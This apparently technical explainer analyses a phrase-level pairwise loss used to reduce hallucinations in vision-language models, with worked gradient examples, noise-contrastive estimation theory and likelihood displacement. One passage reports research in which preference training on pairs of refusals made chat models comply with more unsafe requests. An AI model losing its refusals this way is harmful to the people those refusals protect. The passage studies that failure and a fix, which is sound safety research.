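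### What the loss would teach with unlimited data

Suppose a single context allows many correct and many hallucinated words. Correct words come from a distribution P, hallucinated words come independently from a distribution Q, and every word has nonzero probability under both distributions. Training then brings the model's probabilities to a distribution other than P.

Take any two words, a and b. Training includes pairs with a as the correct word and b as the hallucinated one, at a rate of P(a)Q(b), and pairs the other way round, at a rate of P(b)Q(a). Let d be the logit of a minus the logit of b. These pairs contribute

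P(a)Q(b) · log(1 + exp(−d)) + P(b)Q(a) · log(1 + exp(d))

This is lowest when the probability the model gives to a in a choice between the two equals the share of these pairs in which a is the correct word. Solving for d gives

d = log[ P(a)/Q(a) ] − log[ P(b)/Q(b) ]

One set of logits, log(P/Q) plus any constant, satisfies this for all pairs of words at once. The softmax then gives probabilities proportional to P/Q. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a loss with the same form apart from a scaling factor. That loss trains a small scoring layer on top of a frozen image-and-text model, but the argument also applies to the logits of a language model in one shared context.

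Suppose the shirt is off-white, and people describe it as white, cream or grey:

| Word | P (correct) | Q (hallucinated) | P/Q | Model's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| cream | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| grey | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

"Grey" is the right word 10% of the time, but the trained model would use it only 4% of the time because it appears so often among the hallucinated words. If the hallucinated words were spread evenly over the three options, the model's probabilities would match P. If Q were the same as P, each word would have a probability of one third, and the model's probabilities would no longer carry any information about the shirt.

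The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the correct wordings from the hallucinated ones, whether or not it relates to truth. In one test, Li and colleagues trained the scoring layer to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images. The layer then identified the better of two responses only 36% of the time on a benchmark, worse than guessing. When it chose among a model's own captions, its picks contained more hallucinations than random picks. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise human authorship. Changing a single fact within a caption avoids this problem, because the author, style and length stay nearly the same. DPA's replacements have a similar advantage.

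### The correction in noise-contrastive estimation

The idea of learning by telling real data from artificial data goes back to *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010). It fitted statistical models by using logistic regression to separate observed data from generated noise, with the model's log-density inside the regression. The method works for models whose probabilities don't add up to 1, so language models could use it to avoid summing scores over the whole vocabulary at every step, which took a lot of computation. Mnih and Teh applied it to language models in 2012, and word2vec used a closely related method to learn word representations in 2013. DPA computes the full softmax anyway, so saving computation isn't its reason for using the logistic form.

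Noise-contrastive estimation recovers P because it corrects for Q. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses a ranking version in which the model must pick out the real word from several noise words. This version subtracts the log of each word's noise probability from its score before comparing the words. The corrected score tends to log(P/Q) as before, so the score itself tends to log P. Ma and Collins prove that this works with any number of noise words, including one, as long as the model can represent P. With one noise word and no correction, their loss is the single-token pairwise loss.

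Word2vec also leaves out the correction. As a result, if the noise words follow general word frequencies, its scores estimate how much more often a word appears in a context than in general. That suits learning word representations, but a language model's probabilities should reflect how often each word is right. Adding the correction to DPA would be difficult because it requires the probability that Gemini would choose each replacement.

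The P/Q result assumes that the hallucinated words are independent of the correct ones, but DPA makes each hallucinated phrase by editing a particular correct phrase. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) studies noise made from the data in this way. If the chance of changing a into b equals the chance of changing b into a, the noise terms cancel, and the plain loss recovers P with no correction. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) reaches the same simplified ratio.

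An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the pairing matters. The correct word is "white" 80% of the time and "cream" 20%, and the edit always swaps them, so the hallucinated word is "white" 20% of the time and "cream" 80%. If training paired correct and hallucinated words at random, the model would favour "white" by 16 to 1, or about 94%. If training pairs each correct word with the word that replaced it, the model favours "white" by 4 to 1, or 80%, which is exactly P.

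DPA's edits are probably not symmetric. A language model asked for a plausible replacement is likely to choose common objects, so it would change a kumquat into an orange more often than the reverse. If it made the first change 30% of the time and the second 1%, the loss would favour "kumquat" over "orange" 30 times more than the true frequencies justify. It is unclear how large this effect is in the real data, but it would tend to penalise common objects, which models also hallucinate most often.

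Ceylan and Gutmann also found that the difficulty of the comparison matters. They tested data that lay on a ring, where ordinary noise mostly fell inside the ring and was easy to tell apart from the data. Noise made by altering the data points stayed close to the ring and reduced the estimation error by about a factor of ten. But noise that is too close is also of little use, because as its distance from the data shrinks to zero, their loss approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. DPA's data includes examples of both extremes, such as the snowboarder with a hat on his hand and the snowy slope that becomes a snowy hill.

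### When the correct and hallucinated words do not overlap

Sarkar and colleagues state that the correct and hallucinated concepts do not overlap, whereas so far every word has had some chance of being correct and some chance of being hallucinated. For a given photograph and preceding text, the data will usually contain only one correct phrase and one hallucinated phrase, and their roles never switch.

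In that case the loss has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and it has no threshold at which the preference is strong enough. Li and colleagues likewise show in their proof that the best margin is infinite where only one of the two distributions gives a word any probability. Logistic regression has the same problem with perfectly separable data.

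Mistakes in the data can make the best margin finite. If 5% of the pairs had the wrong label and the model could not tell which, the best margin would be log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, a preference of 19 to 1. A model that memorised individual photographs could fit the mislabelled pairs too and push their margins up.

Many words, such as "shirt", are also correct in one photograph and a planted error in another. If the model relies on the text and makes little use of the image, the best it could do is favour words that are more often correct than planted. This is the P/Q result again, with P and Q now averaged over many pictures. Such a model would write "tomato" less often because Gemini often planted tomatoes, even when there was one in the picture. The loss alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has become better at checking the image, though coverage scores can help.

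In practice, DPA stops well short of an extreme margin. Training makes a single pass through the data, in 342 steps, and the KL term limits how far the model can move. Sarkar and colleagues plot loss curves for different strengths of that term, and the curves lie roughly between 0.58 and 0.40. If every pair had the same loss, the probability of the correct phrase in a two-way choice would rise from about 56% to about 67%. But an average of 0.40 could also mean that half the pairs are at 0.1 and the other half are still at 0.7.

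## Which tokens the gradient raises and lowers

The gradient of a loss gives, for each number in a model, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Training moves the number the other way, by the gradient times a learning rate. Training changes the weights, which determine the logits, but it is easier to see which tokens a loss favours if we pretend at first that training changes each logit directly. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of −0.60 on a logit would then raise that logit by 0.06.

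### Two words in the same context

In the example of the man in the white shirt, the model gives "white" 30%, "black" 45% and all other words 25%. Both words have the same softmax denominator, Z, so log Z cancels from the margin and the loss depends on only two logits, z_c and z_h:

loss = log(1 + exp(z_h − z_c))

The derivative of log(1 + exp(u)) is exp(u) / (1 + exp(u)). Here exp(u) is p_h / p_c, which gives

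gradient on z_c = −p_h / (p_c + p_h)

gradient on z_h = +p_h / (p_c + p_h)

gradient on every other logit = 0

In the example, the gradient on each of the two logits has magnitude p_h / (p_c + p_h) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. A training step raises the logit of "white", lowers the logit of "black" by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged.

The push is also the probability that the model would pick the hallucinated word if it had to choose between that word and the correct one. It is 0.98 at a margin of −4, 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so it is largest for the pairs the model still gets wrong. This is less helpful when the label is wrong. If Gemini changes "snowy slope" to the equally accurate "snowy hill" and the model prefers "hill", the push against that harmless word is above 0.5.

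The probabilities of the other words do change a little, because they share a denominator with the pair. For a small learning rate η,

change in p_k = −η · push · p_k · (p_c − p_h)

for any other word k. These words gain probability while the hallucinated word is ahead and lose it once the correct word is ahead. The correct word always gains and the hallucinated word always loses, as long as training really can move the logits one by one.

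### Cross-entropy, unlikelihood and the pairwise loss compared

An alternative, the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p_h), penalises the hallucinated word without using the correct one. The table shows the gradients of three losses on the same distribution and the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 0.1. For the last column, suppose that the remaining 25% all belongs to one word, "grey".

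| Loss | Gradient: correct | Gradient: hallucinated | Gradient: rest in total | Probabilities after one step (white / black / grey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_c | −0.70 | +0.45 | +0.25 | 32.3% / 43.2% / 24.5% |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p_h) | −0.245 | +0.45 | −0.205 | 31.0% / 43.3% / 25.7% |
| Pairwise, log(1 + p_h/p_c) | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0 | 32.1% / 42.7% / 25.2% |

Each row of gradients sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit would not change any probability.

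The cross-entropy gradient is p_c − 1 for the correct word and p, the word's own probability, for each of the others. "Black" gets 0.45 because the model gives it 45%, and "grey" gets 0.25, even if grey would be a fair description of the shirt. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy in reinforcement-learning terms as giving every wrong token a reward of zero rather than a penalty.

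For unlikelihood, the gradient on the hallucinated word's logit is p_h, and the gradient on the logit of each other word k is −p_h · p_k / (1 − p_h). The loss therefore raises the logits of "white" and "grey" in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of which is correct. If the model had given "red" 30% and "white" 5%, unlikelihood would have raised the logit of "red" six times as much as that of "white".

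The pairwise loss lowers "black" the most of the three and raises "white" nearly as much as cross-entropy does. The difference in how far they lower "black" is larger when both words are rare. If "white" and "black" each had a probability of 2%, cross-entropy would push "black" down by only 0.02, while the pairwise loss would push it down by 0.5. That can be useful for an error that appears once in fifty descriptions, but the pairwise loss pushes just as hard on two words that the model would almost never write.

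The two losses become the same when the correct and hallucinated tokens together hold all the probability. Suppose the right answer to a yes/no question is "no" and the model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%. The pairwise loss pushes "no" up by 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70, and cross-entropy pushes it up by 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. DPA's roughly 1,500 yes/no pairs are close to this case, since a model asked for a one-word answer will rarely write anything but "yes" or "no". Training on them is therefore almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Even if these pairs caused all of the gain in AMBER F1 that came with them, that gain is poor evidence that the pairwise loss is better than cross-entropy.

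### When the two words follow different text

Most of DPA's altered tokens follow different text from their counterparts, so log Z no longer cancels from the margin. The gradients become

correct text: −w(1 − p) on the correct token, +w · p on each other token

hallucinated text: +w(1 − p) on the hallucinated token, −w · p on each other token

Here p is a token's probability at that point in its own text, and w is the push calculated from the whole phrases. With the earlier figures of 0.20 for "white shirt" and 0.12 for "black dress", w is 0.12/(0.20 + 0.12), or 0.375.

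| Token | Text before it | Probability | Gradient on its logit | Gradient on all others in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | A young man in a | 0.4 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| shirt | A young man in a white | 0.5 | −0.188 | +0.188 |
| black | A young woman in a | 0.3 | +0.263 | −0.263 |
| dress | A young woman in a black | 0.4 | +0.225 | −0.225 |

On the correct text, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by w. After "A young man in a", it raises "white" and lowers each alternative, including "black", only in proportion to that alternative's probability. On the hallucinated text, the gradient has the same form but the opposite sign. After "A young woman in a", it lowers "black" and raises every other token, including "red" and "green", which are as wrong as "black".

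In the skateboarding pair, only the first altered words, "man" and "woman", are compared directly. If two words begin with the same token, the gradient's effects on that token cancel and the comparison moves to the next one. Sarkar and colleagues count an average of 8.1 altered phrases per sample, so only about one phrase in eight begins in a context that both responses share. In detailed descriptions, it is about one in eleven. The published loss averages within each response first, which gives these phrases a larger share of the weight. Based on the average number of phrases for each type of data, that share is roughly a fifth, and more than a third of that fifth comes from the yes/no questions.

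DPA restricts its pairwise term to altered phrases, but for most of them the correct and hallucinated wordings follow different text. The model learns to write "white shirt" in a true description and to avoid "black dress" in a false one. The penalty on "black dress" can affect true descriptions only through the weights that the two contexts share.

### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of a token in the hallucinated text raises the probabilities of other tokens by unequal amounts. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this closely, because their training also penalises tokens in wrong answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same pattern, in which every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability. Its formula also multiplies by the penalised token's probability, because its training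 objective uses probabilities instead of their logarithms.

A rising logit still doesn't guarantee a rising probability. Working through the softmax for the hallucinated text, another token k gains probability only if

p_k + p_h > Σ p²

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the hallucinated word is the most probable one, every alternative gains, because the sum can't be larger than the highest probability. If it is an unlikely word, most alternatives can lose. Suppose that after "A young woman in a" the model gives "white" 80%, "grey" 15% and "black" 1%, with the other 4% spread thinly. The sum of squares is about 0.66. Penalising "black" then raises "white", at 0.80 + 0.01, but lowers "grey", at 0.15 + 0.01. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) reports the same split. A penalty on the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while a penalty on a lower-ranked one can concentrate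 it on the top token.

If several other tokens are about equally likely, they share the probability that a penalised token loses. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) analyses a case where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability in equal parts. When training penalises one of them, the others gain almost everything it loses, and the thousands of rare tokens gain almost nothing. Hallucinations can easily fit this case. If a model splits most of its probability evenly among three wrong colours, penalising the one in the hallucinated text mostly raises the probability of the other two.

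Researchers call the concentration on the top token the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the negative gradients behind it also occur in DPO and in machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. A plain reversed cross-entropy is especially prone to keep pushing the hallucinated token down, because its push is 1 − p_h, which grows towards 1 as the token becomes rare. DPA multiplies that push by w, which shrinks as the margin grows. If "black" has 1% in its text and the correct phrase has 80% in its own, w is only 0.012. But w can stay large when the correct phrase is improbable too. With a correct phrase at 0.5%, w would be 0.67, and training would take a large step to lower the probability of a word the model was already unlikely to write.

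### Early uses of unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training began as a remedy for repetition. Language models of 2019 often fell into loops when they always wrote the most probable next word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added the unlikelihood loss to cross-entropy and used the earlier words of each passage as the words to penalise, leaving out the correct next word. With a weight of α on the unlikelihood term, the gradient of the combined loss is

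correct word: −1 + p_c · (1 − α · p_h / (1 − p_h))

penalised word: +p_h · (1 + α)

each other word: +p_k · (1 − α · p_h / (1 − p_h))

For the shirt, with α equal to 1, this gives gradients of −0.945 for the correct word, +0.90 for "black" and +0.045 for the remaining words. Cross-entropy pushes the remaining words down and unlikelihood pushes them up, and the two nearly cancel. Once the penalised word has more than half of the probability, the upward push is larger. If "black" had 60% and the remaining words 20%, their gradient would be −0.10, so training would push up words such as "grey" and "green" because the model had given "black" too much probability.

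On Wikipedia text, a model trained only with cross-entropy repeated 44.2% of its four-word sequences, compared with 0.6% in human text. Training with the combined loss lowered this to 28.3%. Welleck and colleagues then had the model continue passages and penalised the words in any sequence it repeated. After 1,500 of these updates, the rate was 5.8%, while perplexity had risen from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the original's in 41 of 50 comparisons that used a search over several candidate continuations instead of always choosing the top word.

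In one side experiment, they penalised a random 10% of the words the model generated instead of repeated words. Repetition fell from 42.9% to 25.3% on their validation data, compared with 13.0% when they penalised repeats. Picking the right words clearly helped, but much of the improvement didn't depend on it. Without a similar control that penalises randomly chosen tokens, a hallucination study can't show how much of its gain comes from identifying the right errors.

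Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied unlikelihood to a problem closer to hallucination. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, they trained a chatbot not to contradict what it had said before. Their data came from sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral or contradicts it. They used cross-entropy on the consistent replies and unlikelihood on every token of the contradictory ones.

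Before this training, the model found contradictions easier to predict than neutral replies, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 36.7, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the sentence they contradict. Afterwards, perplexity was 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral replies. When the model was tested on pairs of one neutral and one contradictory reply, the share of pairs in which the neutral reply had the lower perplexity rose from 18% to 78%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation went from 11.4 to 11.9. In a version with whole dialogues as context, that share rose less, from 36.8% to 69.8%.

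Individual examples suggest that the model did more than avoid certain words. After a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker did like running, both changes reversed. Another contradiction changed twelve years in real estate to fifteen, and its perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6. DPA makes the same kind of edit. These tests scored human-written replies. They did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies, which is what a user would notice.

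Penalising every token of a false sentence can also suppress harmless words that it shares with a correct one, a problem the pairwise loss avoids. Suppose a consistent reply and a contradictory one to the same remark both begin with "I". Cross-entropy raises the logit of "I" with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p, and unlikelihood lowers it with a gradient of magnitude p. With equal weights, the two balance at a probability of 50%, although 95% may have been reasonable. In a pairwise loss over both replies, the shared word would contribute the same log-probability to each side and cancel.

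### Several wrong words at once

The pairwise loss extends naturally to a list of wrong words. The contrastive token loss of Jiang and colleagues, which they built against repetition, is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(z_neg − z_c))

where the sum runs over the negatives, the words to penalise. With S for the sum of the negatives' probabilities, the gradient is −S / (p_c + S) on the correct word, +p_neg / (p_c + S) on each negative and zero on everything else.

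Suppose the correct word, "white", has 30%, "black" 45% and "red" 5%, and both "black" and "red" are negatives. S is 0.50, so the combined loss pushes "white" up by 0.625. It pushes "black" down by 0.5625 and "red" down by 0.0625, in proportion to their probabilities. Two separate pairwise losses would push "black" down by 0.60 and "red" by 0.14, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The combined loss therefore applies nearly all of its downward push to the most likely error. Separate losses push harder on less likely errors, which could matter if the model switches to "red" once it has learned to avoid "black".

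Unlikelihood behaves strangely with several negatives. Each term raises every word except its own, including the other negatives, so the gradient on negative i is

p_i · (1 − Σ p_j / (1 − p_j))

with the sum over the other negatives. If two negatives have 60% and 30%, the gradient on the less likely one is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6/0.4), or −0.15. Training would raise the logit of a word that the researchers had listed as wrong. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason for their own loss, whose gradient lowers every negative's logit.

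Their list of negatives kept duplicates, so a word that appeared three times counted three times in the sum. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small for 50,000 steps and applied the new loss to stretches of 150 tokens. Longer or shorter stretches left more repetition, as did taking the negatives from far fewer than 60 preceding tokens. In the test where their method left 0.8% of four-token sequences repeated, unlikelihood on single tokens left 33.9%, and adding Welleck and colleagues' penalty on generated text left 14.4%.

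That comparison probably overstates the new loss's advantage. Jiang and colleagues trained the stronger unlikelihood method with a lower learning rate because a higher one produced ungrammatical strings of the same word, although they report that the higher rate also reduced measured repetition. In a human comparison that excluded very repetitive texts, judges preferred the contrastive model's continuation 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model's 43%, which is not a significant difference. When the contrastive model was compared with text written by people, judges preferred the model's continuation 27% of the time and the human text 67%. The model's continuations contained many invented facts, such as Henry VIII granting a building permit in the year 758. The loss trained the model to avoid repeating recent words and did not take into account whether a sentence was true.

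For hallucination, the negatives would have to come from another source. They could be several wrong colours for one shirt, for example, but DPA's data supplies only one replacement for each phrase.

### Shared weights move other words too

A language model has no separate dial for each logit. In Jiang and colleagues' notation, a logit is the product of two lists of numbers, or vectors. One, h, summarises the context, and the other, W, belongs to the word. For a pair in the same context, the pairwise gradient on h is −push · (W_c − W_h). If training changes only h, one step changes the logit of any word k by

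η · push · W_k · (W_c − W_h)

Suppose the vector for "white" is (1, 0), for "black" (0, 1), for "cream" (0.8, 0.1) and for "navy" (0.1, 0.9). With a push of 0.60 and a learning rate of 0.1, the logit of "cream" rises by 0.042 and that of "navy" falls by 0.048, even though the loss has zero gradient with respect to both logits. This side effect is useful here because a model that has learned the shirt is white should also assign "navy" a lower probability. With other vectors, the correct word can lose probability while the margin grows, which is called likelihood displacement.

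The same thing happens between different contexts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how one training example changes the model's predictions in another context. To a first approximation, the change in log-probabilities is the product of the learning rate, the gradient on the logits in the training example, a measure of how strongly the weights connect the two contexts, and a softmax term that turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The gradients worked out above are only one of these factors. The connection between contexts depends on the whole network, so it can't be derived from the loss formula alone.

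DPA relies on that connection for a penalty on a false description to affect a true one, but the same connection can also do harm. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that penalising certain tokens in wrong answers substantially lowers the likelihood of correct answers, and it reduces the penalty on those tokens. Analysing logits alone is still a useful guide. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the preferred and rejected halves of DPO as ordinary and reversed gradient steps in a simple one-layer model, and reports that several effects in that model also appear in fine-tuning real language models.

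Sarkar and colleagues show that the pairwise loss, acting almost alone, can disrupt words outside the pairs. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the weight on the KL term cut from 0.4 to 0.01. When asked for a one-sentence caption of a painting, the model described a white house with a pink house with a large white house, and kept repeating itself until the text broke off. With the weight at 0.4, it described a house with a white porch and pink flowers.

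## When the correct token loses probability too, and how training prevents it

Training on the pairwise loss can widen the gap between the correct and the hallucinated token while both lose probability, because the model's logits share weights. In this effect, called likelihood displacement, the lost probability goes to other tokens, which may be harmless or worse than the original hallucination.

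### An example with three words

Suppose the model is about to name the colour of a white shirt. As before, each logit is the dot product of the context vector h and the word's vector W. The word vectors are (1, 1) for "white", (1, 0) for the hallucinated word "black", and (−1, 2) for "red", which is also wrong. If h is (0.92, 1.61), the model gives "white" 50%, "black" 10% and "red" 40%.

If training changes only h, the pairwise loss moves it in the direction of the "white" vector minus the "black" vector, which is (0, 1). For each unit of movement, the logit of "white" rises by 1, that of "black" stays the same and that of "red" rises by 2. The softmax turns these into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average rise:

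average rise = 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.3

The log-probabilities therefore change at rates of −0.3 for "white", −1.3 for "black" and +0.7 for "red". The margin grows at a rate of 1, as the loss intends, but the correct word becomes less likely. Larger movements in the same direction give:

| Movement of h | "white" | "black" | "red" | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.182 |
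| 0.5 | 41% | 5% | 54% | 0.114 |
| 1 | 31% | 2% | 67% | 0.071 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.4% | 85% | 0.027 |

Someone who watched only the loss would think that training was going well.

If training instead changes the word vectors and leaves h alone, the logit of "white" rises, that of "black" falls by the same amount and that of "red" doesn't change, so "white" always gains probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) proves this for a model that starts with its probability spread evenly over a set of candidate tokens. In the shirt example, training h and the word vectors at the same learning rate would raise the log-probability of "white" at a rate of about 1.8, because changing the word vectors has a larger effect than changing h. The arithmetic therefore shows that displacement can happen, but not how often it does.

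Yuan and colleagues also give a rule that covers any set of weights. Let g_c be the gradient of the correct wording's log-probability and g_h that of the hallucinated one. After one small step,

change in log p_c ≈ C · (|g_c|² − g_c · g_h)

change in log p_h ≈ C · (g_c · g_h − |g_h|²)

where C is the learning rate times the push. For h in the shirt example, |g_c|² is 0.73, g_c · g_h is 1.03 and |g_h|² is 2.33, which gives −0.3 and −1.3 again. The correct wording gains only if the product of the two gradients is smaller than |g_c|². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. It can also work the other way and raise both wordings, in which case the model becomes more likely to hallucinate although its loss has improved. In their experiments the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which favours a fall in both.

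### One prompt and one pair of tokens

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and tested for it in a nearly minimal setting. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model agrees or disagrees with a single token. The researchers chose a preferred and a dispreferred token from a short list that included "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one pass, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives averages over the ten runs, including the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training.

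| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
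| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless because Llama-3-8B mostly moved probability between "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front, which the tokenizer treats as separate tokens. The falls are dangerous in the rows where the two tokens being compared had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

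Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in probability to long responses, large numbers of training examples or the initial fine-tuning. This design rules out the first two, and Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning. Unlike the pairwise loss, DPO compares the model with a reference model, but for a single pair the reference only adds a constant to the margin, which changes the size of each step but not its direction. Razin and colleagues' theory also covers the pairwise loss, since it applies to any loss that is a convex, decreasing function of the margin.

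The theory traces the effect in these runs to the word vectors. The correct token's log-probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

W_c · W_h + Σ p(z) · W_z · (W_c − W_h)

where z runs over all the other tokens. The first part is large when the two words have similar vectors. The second is large when some other likely word points in the direction of their difference, as "red" does in the shirt example. "No" and "Never" presumably share most of what makes them negative, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that shared meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes".

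### How similarity between responses matters

For responses of many tokens, the vectors h matter as well as the word vectors. Razin and colleagues derive a score for this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the vectors h from which the model predicts each token of the correct response and call the total S_c. Do the same for the hallucinated response to get S_h. Then

CHES = S_c · S_h − |S_c|²

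A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and displacement should be worse. For two single-token responses to the same prompt, S_c and S_h are the same vector, so the score is zero. CHES therefore gives "No over Never" and "No over Yes" the same score, and checking such pairs would require the word vectors instead.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses always lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and they gained probability in the groups with low scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two final h vectors predicted displacement.

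They then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and another model labelled them as refusals or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability to compliance, much as training on "No" over "Never" had moved it to "Yes".

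Adding a supervised term, ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred response, to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores also prevented it, and raised refusal rates by more. This worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Normalising was necessary because nearly all the h vectors have positive inner products with one another, so length alone raises a rejected response's score.

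### What this implies for small edits

This looks like a problem for DPA, because its correct and hallucinated responses are nearly the same text. If S_c and S_h have equal length, the highest possible CHES score is zero, and a pair that differs in only a few words should come close to it. Gemini also replaces each item with another of the same type, such as "white" with "black", and the two probably have similar word vectors. Edit distance failed as a predictor, but that is only mildly reassuring, because general preference datasets probably contain few near-copies.

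Yuan and colleagues analyse how one step of whole-response DPO changes the correct response when the two responses are near-copies that differ by one token in the middle. In the correct response, the tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the differing token gains probability, and the shared tokens after it lose some. The last result assumes that the model is more confident of the shared words when they follow the correct text. For example, if the model gives the next shared word 90% after the correct token and 60% after the hallucinated one, the loss raises the word's logit in the first text in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and lowers it in the second in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, with the same constant for both. If the two contexts use nearly the same weights, the word loses probability overall. When the shared ending is longer, more words lose probability.

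They checked this by training GPT-2 small to label short messages as positive or negative. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the correct one lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were very similar. The results don't fully match the theory, because by their gradient condition the correct answer should still have gained probability in the cases with shared endings. They suggest that the approximation behind the condition was too loose there.

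DPA leaves the shared words out of its pairwise term, so it should avoid most of this second problem. Similar word vectors and similar contexts remain a problem because both affect the altered phrases themselves. Phrase-level losses therefore probably suffer less displacement than whole-response losses on the same edited pairs, but are not immune. This is an inference, because neither Razin and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested DPA, and the training curves from Sarkar and colleagues show only the pairwise loss and the KL term, which would not reveal a fall in the probability of the correct phrases. Logging the average log-probability of those phrases during training would show whether it falls.

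### The squeezing effect

Razin and colleagues explain which pairs cause displacement. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on where the probability goes. They tracked a range of responses during DPO, including variations on the preferred response, and found that none became more likely. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on the most likely token.

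Suppose a model gives "red" 60%, "white" 30% and "black" 10%, and training only penalises "black", by reversing cross-entropy. With a learning rate of 1, which is far too high for real training but shows the pattern quickly, the probabilities become:

| Steps | "red" | "white" | "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |

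"Black" starts with a probability of only 10%, but "red" gains nearly 30 percentage points, mostly from "white", because the logit for "red" rises the most at every step. Ren and Sutherland show that the effect is stronger when the penalised token is less likely and when the distribution is more concentrated, as it often is in a pretrained model.

A pairwise loss pushes the correct word up, which counteracts the squeeze. When both words in a pair share a context, this push outweighs the squeeze, as long as training changes each logit independently. Most of DPA's pairs don't share a context, so no upward push on the correct word offsets the penalty in the hallucinated text.

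The squeezing effect is another reason on-policy pairs work better. Responses that a model wrote itself tend to be likely under that model, so penalising them causes less squeezing, whereas a planted error may be very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a similar point about models that read images, attributing the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's built-in weighting often doesn't shrink the gradient from the rejected response enough. Some of DPA's stranger edits look like easy negatives.

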